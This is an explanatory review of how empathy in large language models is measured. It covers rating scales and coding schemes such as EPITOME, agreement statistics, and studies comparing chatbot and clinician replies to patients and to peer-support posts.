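# How Empathy Is Evaluated in Large Language Models, and How Far the Results Generalise

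## What does it mean to measure empathy in a language model?

Evaluating empathy in a large language model (LLM) means testing how well it responds to what people feel and to the situation they are in. An LLM, or "model" for short, is a system trained on text that replies to written or spoken input. Most tests belong to one of four settings: answers to patients, counselling and peer support, emotional intelligence tests, and questions about group identity. The subject matters in practice because people already seek emotional support or mental health advice from AI. Surveys mentioned in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults, and 13% of adolescents, have done so.

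An empathy test usually produces a score, whose meaning depends on which part of empathy the researchers meant to measure and who did the scoring.

### The components of empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts, and *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what another person thinks and feels, and why. *Affective empathy* is sharing the other person's feeling. *Empathic concern*, also known as motivational empathy, is the motive to help. These parts can easily occur separately. A skilled interrogator may understand a suspect's fear without sharing it or wishing to relieve it, and a bystander at an accident may share so much of the distress that he cannot help.

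Not everybody uses the words this way. The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Davis and his coauthors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

Studies define affective empathy differently. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as the capacity to generate a response that suits the other person's state. A model that writes a fitting condolence has affective empathy by that definition, but the definition that Lee and colleagues use requires the model to feel something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) tentatively concludes that models are better at cognitive than at affective empathy, so readers need to check what each underlying study counted as affective. One of those studies gave models a questionnaire about their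 own feelings, which is a poor way to measure affective empathy.

### Displayed, perceived and felt empathy

Most researchers leave aside whether a model feels anything. Lee and colleagues state that it does not, and then study how empathic its text seems to people. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, likewise exclude empathy as a trait and look at how words may make someone feel understood. The choice is partly practical, because anyone can read a model's reply but there is no accepted test for feeling in a machine. *From Encoding to Generation* looks beyond the text at whether a model's internal states represent the user's emotion and carry it through to the response, though even clear evidence of this would not show that the model feels anything.

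That leaves two things to score. *Displayed empathy* is what a reply expresses, and *perceived empathy* is how empathetic it seems to the person rating it. Perceived empathy can change even when displayed empathy doesn't. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues, finds that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate a text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it.

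People's ratings of one component of empathy may also partly reflect the other. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied how much affective and cognitive empathy a model displayed. More affective empathy made the model seem warmer, and more cognitive empathy made it seem more competent. But when the model displayed minimal affective empathy, a moderate amount of cognitive empathy also raised the *affective* empathy that people perceived, apparently because they inferred feeling from understanding.

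### Three viewpoints

Three kinds of people can score empathy: the empathiser, who reports on himself or herself; the recipient of the reply; and a third party, who reads the exchange but took no part in it. Third parties are the most common choice. Of the datasets reviewed in *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023), 30 used third-party ratings and 13 used the participants' own.

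Self-reports, conversation partners' ratings and third-party ratings of empathy agree little, even when both speakers are human. *Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022) had pairs of crowdworkers read distressing news articles and then chat about them, producing 500 chats. Participants reported their own empathy after reading and rated their partner's after the chat, and other workers rated the chat turn by turn. For the person who opened the conversation, self-reported empathy correlated with the partner's rating at only 0.125, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the other person, the correlation was 0.35. Third-party ratings correlated with partners' ratings at 0.13 and had no significant correlation with self-reports. The gap is partly due to the study's design, because participants reported their empathy for the people in the article,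 while partners rated the empathy they perceived in the chat. Still, conclusions about who was empathetic would have depended on which measure was used.

Human self-reports of empathy have some value. Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Really Empathic?*, found that speakers felt more empathy from listeners who scored high on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, a standard 16-item scale about a person's general tendencies. Listeners' reports of what they had felt during the conversation did not reliably predict how much empathy speakers felt from them. The study was small, with 34 speaker–listener pairs drawn from 18 people at a university.

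Self-report empathy scales are difficult to apply to language models because their items assume that the respondent has a history of being upset. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers cannot meaningfully interview a system about its "trait empathy". *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) nevertheless used a self-report scale to test models that are now old. GPT-4o scored 14 on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, compared with about 44 for psychology undergraduates. On a separate test of emotional understanding, it answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for psychology students.

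Williams and Rosman read this as high cognitive and low affective empathy, but five of the eleven models scored exactly zero. Half of the questionnaire's items are reverse-scored ("Other people's misfortunes do not disturb me a great deal"), so answering "never" to everything would give a score of 32 out of 64 under the standard scoring. The zeros seem more likely to come from models that declined to claim feelings and received no points for those answers.

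A better test of self-report is whether it predicts behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took items from standard questionnaires, four of them on empathy, and turned each into realistic dilemmas. For example, an item about putting oneself in another's shoes when angry became a set of situations in which a user asks for advice and can act either in line with the item or against it. They then compared the self-reports of 25 models with the advice the same models gave. The self-reports often failed even to rank the models correctly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) partly defends self-report, noting that earlier studies gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions and asked about broad traits. It argues that self-report and behaviour agree under some conditions but not others. Self-report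 may therefore still be useful as a quick probe, but not as a substitute for reading what a model writes.

### Scoring formats

The example below and its scores are invented to show what the common formats measure. A user tells a general assistant that she has been rejected from a nursing course for the third year running, and that her mother keeps saying it will happen next time. The model replies, "I'm so sorry. Three rejections in a row would wear anyone down, and I can see why 'next time' isn't much comfort."

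| Format | What the scorer does | Score | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale, third party | Marks how empathic the reply is, from 1 to 5 | 5 | An overall impression of warmth and understanding |
| Rating scale, recipient | The user marks the same scale | 3 | Getting what she came for, here other routes into nursing |
| Coding scheme | Marks three specific behaviours, each from 0 to 2 | 2, 2 and 0 | Particular moves; the reply asks no question |
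| Multiple choice | Checks which emotion the model picks for the user: grateful, discouraged, jealous or proud | Correct | Recognising the emotion; the reply itself plays no part |
| Pairwise choice | Compares the reply with a rival that adds an offer to look for late vacancies | Loss | Beating this particular rival |

The coding scheme in the example is EPITOME, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 and many later studies use. Coders look for emotional reactions (warmth or concern), interpretations (a stated understanding of the person's experience) and explorations (an attempt to learn more). *Agentic Large Language Models* matches emotional reactions to affective empathy and interpretations to cognitive empathy. Explorations have no corresponding type of empathy, and a model could raise its total score by ending every reply with a question.

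Pairwise choices need an extra step, because a pile of wins and losses is not yet a score. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each contestant $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Researchers often convert these to the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On that scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so a high rating means that a contestant is better than the others in the pool, all of which might be poor. The statistical model also places every contestant on a single scale, so it can't represent a cycle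 in which raters prefer A to B for warmth, B to C for insight and C to A for brevity.

### Agreement and validity

When two people score the same replies, researchers want to know how far they agree beyond what luck would produce. Cohen's kappa answers this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters label 100 replies "empathic" or "not empathic" and agree on 80. If each uses both labels equally often, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.6. If each calls 90 of the replies empathic, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa falls slightly below zero. This matters for language models because raters call most of their replies empathic. Scales with several points can use a weighted kappa, which typically penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a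 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for more than two raters.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures only how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the replies. It ranges from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). If one rater scores every reply one point higher than another rater does, their rank correlation is 1 but their kappa is below 1.

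High agreement among raters does not show whose view is right. Kumar and colleagues had the recipients' own ratings for one set of exchanges, and the experts' weighted kappa with those recipients was only 0.11. Untrained crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more, at 0.33, though perhaps only because both groups tend to give high ratings.

Consistency also does not show that a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the quality it is named after. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents a questionnaire built for models, about habits such as hedging and refusing. It did extremely well on the usual internal checks. Answers to related items were consistent with each other, and the same structure reappeared in a second batch of runs. Yet the models' self-descriptions correlated with human ratings of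 their behaviour at 0.09 on average. The questionnaire did not cover empathy as such, but an empathy test could also give the same answer every time while measuring something else, such as a model's trained way of describing itself.

### The first benchmark, and why word overlap failed

Work on empathetic dialogue systems predates today's models. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) released EmpatheticDialogues, which became the standard benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). It holds 24,850 short conversations by 810 American crowdworkers. In each conversation, one worker received an emotion word from a list of 32, described a time they had felt that way, and talked about it with a second worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. A system under test takes the second worker's role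 as listener.

Rashkin and colleagues scored the systems twice. Crowdworkers rated replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, relevance and fluency, and a program computed BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU compares a reply with one that a human actually gave. It takes the share $P_n$ of the reply's word sequences of length $n$ that also occur in the human version, combines the shares for lengths 1 to $N$ with weights $\beta_n$, and multiplies by a penalty $b$ for short replies:

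$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \log P_n\right)$$

This works fairly well for translation, where good versions resemble each other. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) points out that good replies in a conversation need not. Suppose a human had answered the would-be nurse with "Oh no, that's awful! Will you apply again?" The invented reply above shares no words with this one, so it scores zero. Changing "awful" to "great" would make the human's reply inappropriate, but seven of its eight words would still match.

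Overlap scores have matched human judgements poorly. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared the two on Twitter replies and found a rank correlation of 0.36 at best, against 0.95 between two halves of the human judges. On technical support chats they found no relation. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), the correlation between one version of BLEU and human ratings was −0.88, so systems with more overlap tended to be rated lower. Those studies concerned the general quality of replies, but the EmpatheticDialogues results show the same failure for empathy. A system trained only on Reddit conversations had a higher BLEU score than one trained further on the EmpatheticDialogues data with emotion labels added (5.01 against 4.36), but a much lower empathy rating (2.31 against 3.16).

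Human ratings fixed that problem, but the conversations being rated still centre on emotion. Every conversation in EmpatheticDialogues starts from an emotion, and the listener's only task is to respond to it. Rashkin and colleagues left open how a system should balance empathy against staying on topic or providing information. Later tests have clustered in a few domains, mainly medicine and mental health, where conversations also start with someone in distress. A general assistant also gets requests for help with tax forms, spreadsheets and cover letters, sometimes from people who are upset and would rather not discuss it. It is unclear how well a high score with patients, or on a test of emotional understanding, predicts the replies those people will get.

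## Are chatbots more empathetic than clinicians when they answer patients?

When people compare written answers to patients' questions without knowing who wrote them, they usually rate a chatbot's answers as more empathetic than a clinician's. More than a dozen studies have found this, and a few have not. The result applies only to perceived empathy in single written replies, and many of the clinicians' answers came from doctors replying to strangers, often briefly and for free.

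### The 2023 study that set the pattern

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) uses a design that many later studies follow. The researchers drew 195 random exchanges, each a question and a physician's first answer, from October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are doctors. In December 2022, they pasted each question into a new ChatGPT session (GPT-3.5) and saved the reply. They removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", put the two replies in random order, and showed them with the question to three clinicians from a team of five. Each clinician chose the better reply, then rated both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

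The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Its replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.15. Later papers often repeat that 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies averaged 4 ("empathetic") or more, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', a ratio of nearly ten to one. That ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 3 ("moderately empathetic"), the shares are 85.1% and 19.5%, or just over four to one.

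One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave a number for poison control. ChatGPT began "I'm sorry to hear that", explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, and listed the symptoms that would need urgent care. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy, and the physician's scored 2.33. Another person asked whether they should see a doctor after a blow to the head. The physician answered with little more than a list of warning signs. All three clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply, although they rated the information in the physician's reply higher (4.67 against 4.33).

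### What the reviews found

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies, found in a search up to November 2024, that compared language models with health professionals on real patients' questions. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. A slightly different set of 13 had enough data to pool, and all of these tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

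Because the studies used different scales, the reviewers converted each result to a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the ratings:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{chatbot}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

The pooled value, $d$, was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a random chatbot reply has a 73% chance of outscoring a random human one. This chance is calculated as $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

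Results varied widely around the average, from −0.99, which clearly favoured the humans, to 2.08. The reviewers' measure of heterogeneity, $I^2$, was 97%, so nearly all of this variation came from real differences among the studies rather than chance. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03, but given the spread the reviewers estimated among them, another study of the same kind could plausibly produce a result anywhere from about zero to 2.1. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a particular clinic. The reviewers also judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine of the 15 studies and serious in the other six.

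Both exceptions came from dermatology. In one, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathetic than those of GPT-3.5, and lay raters tended to do the same. In the other, researchers counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chats. Med-PaLM 2, a model built for medical questions that had not been instructed to sound empathetic, used fewer of these phrases in total than clinicians did, but more phrases of compassion.

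*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies, six of which were also in the earlier review, so the two reviews are only partly independent. It pooled four of the ten and found a larger effect, 1.02. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier review, which estimated effects of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for three of those four studies. The fourth found practically no difference, so a simple average would be about 0.6. Richter and colleagues had to estimate some of the missing statistics, which may explain the gap, but the 1.02 deserves little weight.

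The study that found no difference is more informative. In 2025 Yan and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease with those of gastroenterologists. ChatGPT scored 3.98 out of 5 for empathy and the gastroenterologists scored 3.95. On excerpts from consultations with several turns, the evaluators rated ChatGPT as less empathetic than the doctors. Richter and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have written fairly empathetic replies, which left a chatbot less room to do better.

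### Patients as raters, and questions in Chinese

The raters in the 2023 study were clinicians, whose idea of good bedside manner might differ from a patient's. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) therefore asked patients. They took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer the public, 20 from each of five fields, and told GPT-4 to answer as a physician. Sixty-four patients from a hospital and partner practices rated both sets of replies without knowing the source. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.18 for empathy and the website's doctors 2.70. Specialists in each field rated the same replies 4.49 and 3.07. The gap was almost the same for patients (1.48 points) as for specialists (1.42), so clinicians' particular preferences are unlikely to explain the earlier result.

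Armbruster and colleagues asked how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, so the ratings may not reflect empathy alone. A reply can be friendly without showing any understanding of the patient's situation. The patients were also rating answers to other people's questions.

A study in Chinese had more mixed results. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, took 239 questions about autism from DXY, a medical website where patients pay for consultations. They kept the typing errors and dialect, and put the questions to GPT-4 and to ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Three chief physicians then rated the chatbots' and doctors' replies. GPT-4 averaged 3.64 for empathy, the doctors 3.13 and ERNIE Bot 3.11. The researchers had expected ERNIE Bot to do better than GPT-4 because it was trained on more Chinese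 text.

However, the reply that the raters thought best was often not the most empathetic one. They chose the doctors' reply in 47% of evaluations, GPT-4's in 35% and ERNIE Bot's in 18%, and they also found the doctors' replies more useful. The doctors did better, for example, when patients asked for particular Chinese books on autism or had misstated their condition.

### Ranking replies to a hospital's own patients

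Forum questions come from strangers. Man Luo and colleagues used messages between doctors and their patients instead, in *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024). They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 491 messages that men treated surgically for prostate cancer had sent through the Mayo Clinic's online portal, with the physicians' replies, and removed identifying details.
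2. They told GPT-4 to act as a urology expert, to respond with empathy, and to stay within 100 words. Its replies averaged 104 words and the physicians' 78.
3. They showed each message and both replies to LLaMA, a different language model, and asked which reply was more empathetic. They did this with no examples, with one example of a patient's choice and his reason for it, and with three. A majority vote across the methods gave a final verdict.
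4. Three patients who had had the same operation compared the replies to 70 of the messages, without knowing which was which. The majority decided.

The LLM judge picked GPT-4's reply in 92% of cases by the final vote, while the patients picked it in 73% (51 of 70). The judge's choices correlated only weakly with the patients', at about 0.2 for the methods that used examples.

The patients did not agree with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, but three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, even if they choose at random. Random choices would rarely split as unevenly as 51 to 19, so these patients did lean towards GPT-4 overall. But their votes are a poor guide to which *particular* replies were more empathetic, so they are a poor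 standard for checking an LLM judge.

A physician can draw on a patient's record, which a chatbot may not have. One man still could not urinate without a catheter and asked whether he should worry. His physician expressed sympathy and told him that this was day six after surgery, that patients need the catheter for six days on average, and that another week would be fine. GPT-4, which had no access to his record, wrote that the problem could be "a sign that there is an underlying issue" and proposed a follow-up. The patient who judged the two replies chose GPT-4's because it recognised the concern and offered a plan, although only the physician's reply included the fact most likely to calm the man who had asked.

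### From "rated higher" to "more empathetic"

Length is an obvious alternative explanation. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. Ayers and colleagues checked whether length mattered by restricting the comparison to longer physician replies. Raters' preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6% overall to 71.4% against physician replies of above-median length, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. But that quarter began at only 62 words, so the check reduced the difference in length without removing it.

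Later work partly answers the objection about length. In the Mayo Clinic study, the model's and physicians' replies were fairly close in length, and patients still tended to favour the model's, though only the model had been instructed to be empathetic. In a small study of questions about breast reconstruction, which Howcroft and colleagues include, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of the surgical staff, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from them. Length therefore probably explains some of the chatbots' lead.

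Acknowledging a fear takes words, so the effect of reply length isn't purely a distortion. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) analysed 65 of the original Reddit exchanges. Trained students, who did not know the source of each reply, coded 13 of its features on a three-point scale. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation of feelings than the physicians' (1.81 against 1.19) and more personalised language or signs of active listening (2.41 against 1.56). The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed (1.11 for ChatGPT against 2.42 for the physicians).

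Unpaid doctors answering questions on a forum are likely to hurry, which makes them a weak comparison group. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) instead paid British health workers, recruited online, to answer nine scenarios, and 30 people rated the replies for compassion. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both averaged 4.1, and the health workers averaged 2.6. But the paid workers also seem to have hurried, since they finished all nine replies in 8 to 15 minutes, or under two minutes each. Some of the scenarios also came from education or customer service.

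Doctors' empathy scores vary more across the studies than ChatGPT's. Out of 5, doctors averaged 2.15 and ChatGPT 3.65 on Reddit, 2.70 and 4.18 on the German website, 3.13 and 3.64 on the paid Chinese platform, and 3.95 and 3.98 in the bowel disease study. The comparison is rough because the studies used different raters and differently worded scales, but it suggests that the size of ChatGPT's lead depends largely on which doctors are writing and under what conditions.

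In only two of the 15 studies in the 2025 review did clinicians answer their own patients with access to their records. In the dermatology study, the doctors were rated more empathetic than the chatbots (−0.99). In the other, on messages to internal medicine clinics, GPT-4 was rated more empathetic by 0.48, about half the pooled effect. Two studies are too few to settle the question, but these are the closest to ordinary care, and they show less of an advantage for chatbots than the studies of forum answers do.

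The scales are also weak, because 14 of the 15 studies measured empathy with an unvalidated method, usually one question. The answer to a single question can easily reflect a good general impression rather than empathy in particular. When Ruben and colleagues asked people about quality, trust and liking as well as empathy, all the answers followed the same pattern. The Chinese results, however, show that raters can separate empathy from overall merit, at least when they are specialists scoring four qualities in turn.

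The exception among the 15 studies used the Consultation and Relational Empathy scale, a validated ten-item questionnaire scored from 10 to 50. As Richter and colleagues describe it, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated answers by ChatGPT and by neurologists. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher, a standardised difference of 0.15, which is the smallest lead in the earlier review's pool. The study covered only four questions and an old model, so the scale may not be the reason the lead was small, although the large leads all come from cruder measures.

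No study in the 2025 review had the replies rated by the people who wrote the questions. Patients with the same illness are closer substitutes than clinicians, and so are people who imagine themselves in the patient's place. Ruben and colleagues asked 1,454 American adults to do this, and they also rated ChatGPT as more empathetic. In the direct replication it scored 3.25 to the clinicians' 2.60, a smaller gap than the 1.5 points found when clinicians were the raters. But a frightened person may want something different from a reply than an onlooker does, an objection that remains largely unanswered. Kumar and colleagues found that experts' scores barely matched those of recipients. The researchers in these studies also did not first check whether a message called for empathy. One of the Mayo Clinic patients, for example, only wanted to confirm the date of his next blood test.

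The raters may also not have been truly blind. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) applied the 2023 design to doctors' questions about medicines, without an empathy score, and then had three raters guess which replies came from ChatGPT. They were right at least 98.6% of the time. Recognising the source could bias scores either way. Ruben and colleagues told some participants that a doctor had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of the truth. ChatGPT's replies scored 3.65 when attributed to a doctor and 3.30 when attributed to a chatbot, so recognition may well shrink a chatbot's lead. On the other hand, the raters in both the 2023 study and the Chinese one were co-authors, who might have hoped for a clear result.

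Finally, the comparisons in both reviews cover only text. They don't score other ways a doctor can show understanding, such as examining the sore place, staying quiet for a moment, or remembering what the patient said at an earlier visit. The results do apply to written messages, which are a growing part of doctors' work, and the chatbots' advantage there has continued with newer models. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, assessors gave physicians' replies, again taken from Reddit, significantly more negative ratings for empathy than those of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

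There is good evidence that chatbots' replies *express* more empathy than the short messages doctors often write, but the evidence is much weaker on whether patients would feel better understood by a chatbot than by their own doctor.

### Editing the doctor's reply

If the advantage lies mostly in the wording, a model could add it to an answer a doctor has already written. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 163 pairs of prostate cancer patients' messages and their physicians' replies. Four models rewrote the replies to sound more empathetic while keeping the meaning. Two LLM judges, which could also declare a tie, ranked the edited version above the original in more than 90% of cases. That figure probably overstates the edits' advantage, since the LLM judge in the 2024 study favoured the model far more often than patients did. The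 new judges agreed with patients more than that judge did, but still not closely.

The researchers also checked what happened to the medical content. A program split each reply into separate medical facts, leaving out expressions of sympathy, and tested whether each fact in one version had support in the other. This gives two scores:

$$\text{fact recall} = \frac{\text{original facts that the edited reply still supports}}{\text{all facts in the original}}$$

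$$\text{fact precision} = \frac{\text{facts in the edited reply that the original supports}}{\text{all facts in the edited reply}}$$

Suppose a doctor's reply contains four facts, and the edited version keeps three and adds two. Recall is then 3/4 and precision is 3/5. Low recall means the edit lost information, and low precision means it introduced medical claims the doctor never made.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.92 for recall and 0.91 for precision. The other three, all smaller open models, kept only 78–80% of the original facts, and 21–25% of the facts in their versions had no support in the original. Two researchers checked one model's edits by hand and confirmed 84% of the flagged additions and 73% of the flagged losses. Many of the rest were only changes of phrasing.

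Some of the additions mattered clinically. Two urologists read the 163 replies that Llama 3.1 had edited and flagged 32. In 13, the model had suggested a follow-up that the doctor had not, which could worry patients and fill appointments unnecessarily. Another 11 contained speculation or mistakes. The rest gave false reassurance, caused needless alarm, or offered unrequested advice, such as a more cushioned seat for a man who wanted to cycle again.

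Asking for more empathy made this worse. When the researchers told Gemini to be "high empathic" and then "extreme empathic", it added more medical claims, and precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then 0.78, while recall held steady. The smaller models also added the largest share of unsupported facts to the shortest replies, which are the most likely to seem cold and in need of editing.

On the 14 questions that general medical knowledge could answer, Gemini's recall rose to 0.99 and its precision to 0.93 when the prompt explicitly limited what it could add. Replies that Gemini wrote from scratch scored 0.39 and 0.40, but the comparison is unfair because a sound answer that makes different points from the doctor's counts as wrong. A better argument for editing is that the other 149 questions, 91% of the total, needed information from the patient's record, which the doctor had and the model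 did not.

The LLM judges ranked the replies written from scratch as the most empathetic, then the freely edited ones, then the strictly edited ones, with the doctors' originals last. In a few cases, they preferred the doctor's original to the edited version. Some of those originals were unusually personal, and in other cases the model had deleted a reference to an earlier conversation between the doctor and the patient.

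## How is empathy scored in counselling and peer support?

On peer support forums, members answer one another's posts about their mental health. Many posters want someone to listen, whereas most people who write to a doctor want medical information, so researchers studying these forums have looked more closely at what an empathetic reply contains. Many of these researchers use EPITOME, the three-part coding scheme from the nursing course example. Studies of therapy tend to score a whole session instead, and empathy accounts for only part of the score.

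### The EPITOME coding scheme

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a scoring framework developed with clinical psychologists. Earlier empathy scales were designed for long, mostly face-to-face conversations, but forum replies are short and carry no tone of voice. Coders read each reply alongside the post it answers and score it on three mechanisms. The table below shows how weak and strong scores differ on each mechanism, using examples from the paper that all reply to someone about to have an anxiety attack.

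| Mechanism | What the coder looks for | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | A stated understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | An attempt to learn about feelings or experiences that the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

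Strong replies are mainly more specific than weak ones. A reply that gives only advice or facts scores 0 on all three mechanisms, as does an abusive one. Adding the scores for reactions ($r$), interpretations ($i$) and explorations ($x$) gives a total out of 6:

$$E = r + i + x, \qquad r, i, x \in \{0, 1, 2\}$$

In an invented example, someone posts that they moved to a new city for work and have spent the last three weekends in bed. Another member replies, "I'm so sad to read this. I understand how you feel. You could look for a running club near you."

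The first sentence names an emotion, so the reply scores 2 for emotional reactions. The second expresses understanding without specifying what is understood, so the reply scores 1 for interpretations. The running club suggestion is advice and adds no points. The reply asks no questions, so it scores 0 for explorations, and its total is 3.

The writer could get all 6 points by changing the second sentence to "Those weekends must be lonely" and adding "Are you missing the people you left behind?" A reply with only the sentence about the running club would score 0, although that sentence may be the one that helps the person.

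Some of the rules suit a human peer better than a language model. A reply can score 2 for interpretations if the person replying describes a similar experience of their own, such as having anxiety attacks too. A language model has had no anxiety attacks, so it could score 2 this way only by making up the experience.

Advice can also earn points if the writer turns it into a question. In a small demonstration, three people rewrote replies using automated feedback based on EPITOME, and their average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One original reply told the person to try meditation. The new version asked whether they had considered it, and Sharma and colleagues counted this as a strong exploration, although the question isn't about the person's feelings.

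### Automating the scores

Eight crowdworkers, trained by phone, coded 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and from TalkLife, a peer support network. The average agreement between them was a kappa of 0.69, fairly high for judgements of this kind. Most replies showed little empathy. About 71% contained no interpretation, 76% no exploration, and only 6% contained a strong emotional reaction.

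Sharma and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that assigns labels, to score replies as the coders had. Its scores matched the coders' for 79% to 93% of replies, depending on the mechanism and the website. High agreement is easier to reach because 0 is such a common score. On TalkLife, a program that always gave 0 for interpretations would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the classifier.

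The classifier also relied little on the original post. Training it on replies alone lowered its accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, although a measure that gives rare labels equal weight fell by as much as eight. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) mentions a similar finding from 2023, that models tend to ignore what the other speaker said. An automated EPITOME score may therefore depend largely on whether a reply contains empathetic phrases, and much less on whether they suit the person.

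Sharma and colleagues also ran the classifier on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, where replies averaged 1.09 points out of 6. Replies with strong empathy received 45% more likes from the original poster than replies with none. Strong explorations, however, received 44% *fewer* likes but 47% more replies. This may be because people click "like" on comforting messages and answer questions. Warmth and questions seem to have different effects on a conversation, which can't be seen from a single total score.

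### Two early tests of language models

*Harnessing Large Language Models' Empathetic Response Generation Capabilities* (Loh and Raamkumar, 2023) applied EPITOME to models that are now old. The paper is about online counselling, but its test items were the opening messages of 2,545 conversations from EmpatheticDialogues, the 2018 crowdworker dataset. The researchers told five language models to listen with empathy, then compared their replies with those from three older dialogue systems, a program that selected from existing replies, and the original human partners.

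Classifiers trained on EPITOME data scored every reply. Loh and Raamkumar combined the "weak" and "strong" scores, so the figures below are the percentages of replies that showed any sign of each mechanism. They cover the humans and four of the five language models.

| Source of the replies | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human partners | 14.0 | 59.6 | 24.7 |
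| GPT-3.5 | 33.9 | 62.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 82.2 | 26.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 58.5 | 21.7 | 53.2 |
| Vicuna | 68.2 | 60.9 | 36.9 |

All five language models expressed emotional reactions more often than the humans, but they had no consistent lead on the other two mechanisms, stating an understanding and asking about feelings or experiences. GPT-4 usually stated an understanding but asked fairly rarely, while PaLM 2, a Google model, seldom stated an understanding but asked twice as often as GPT-4.

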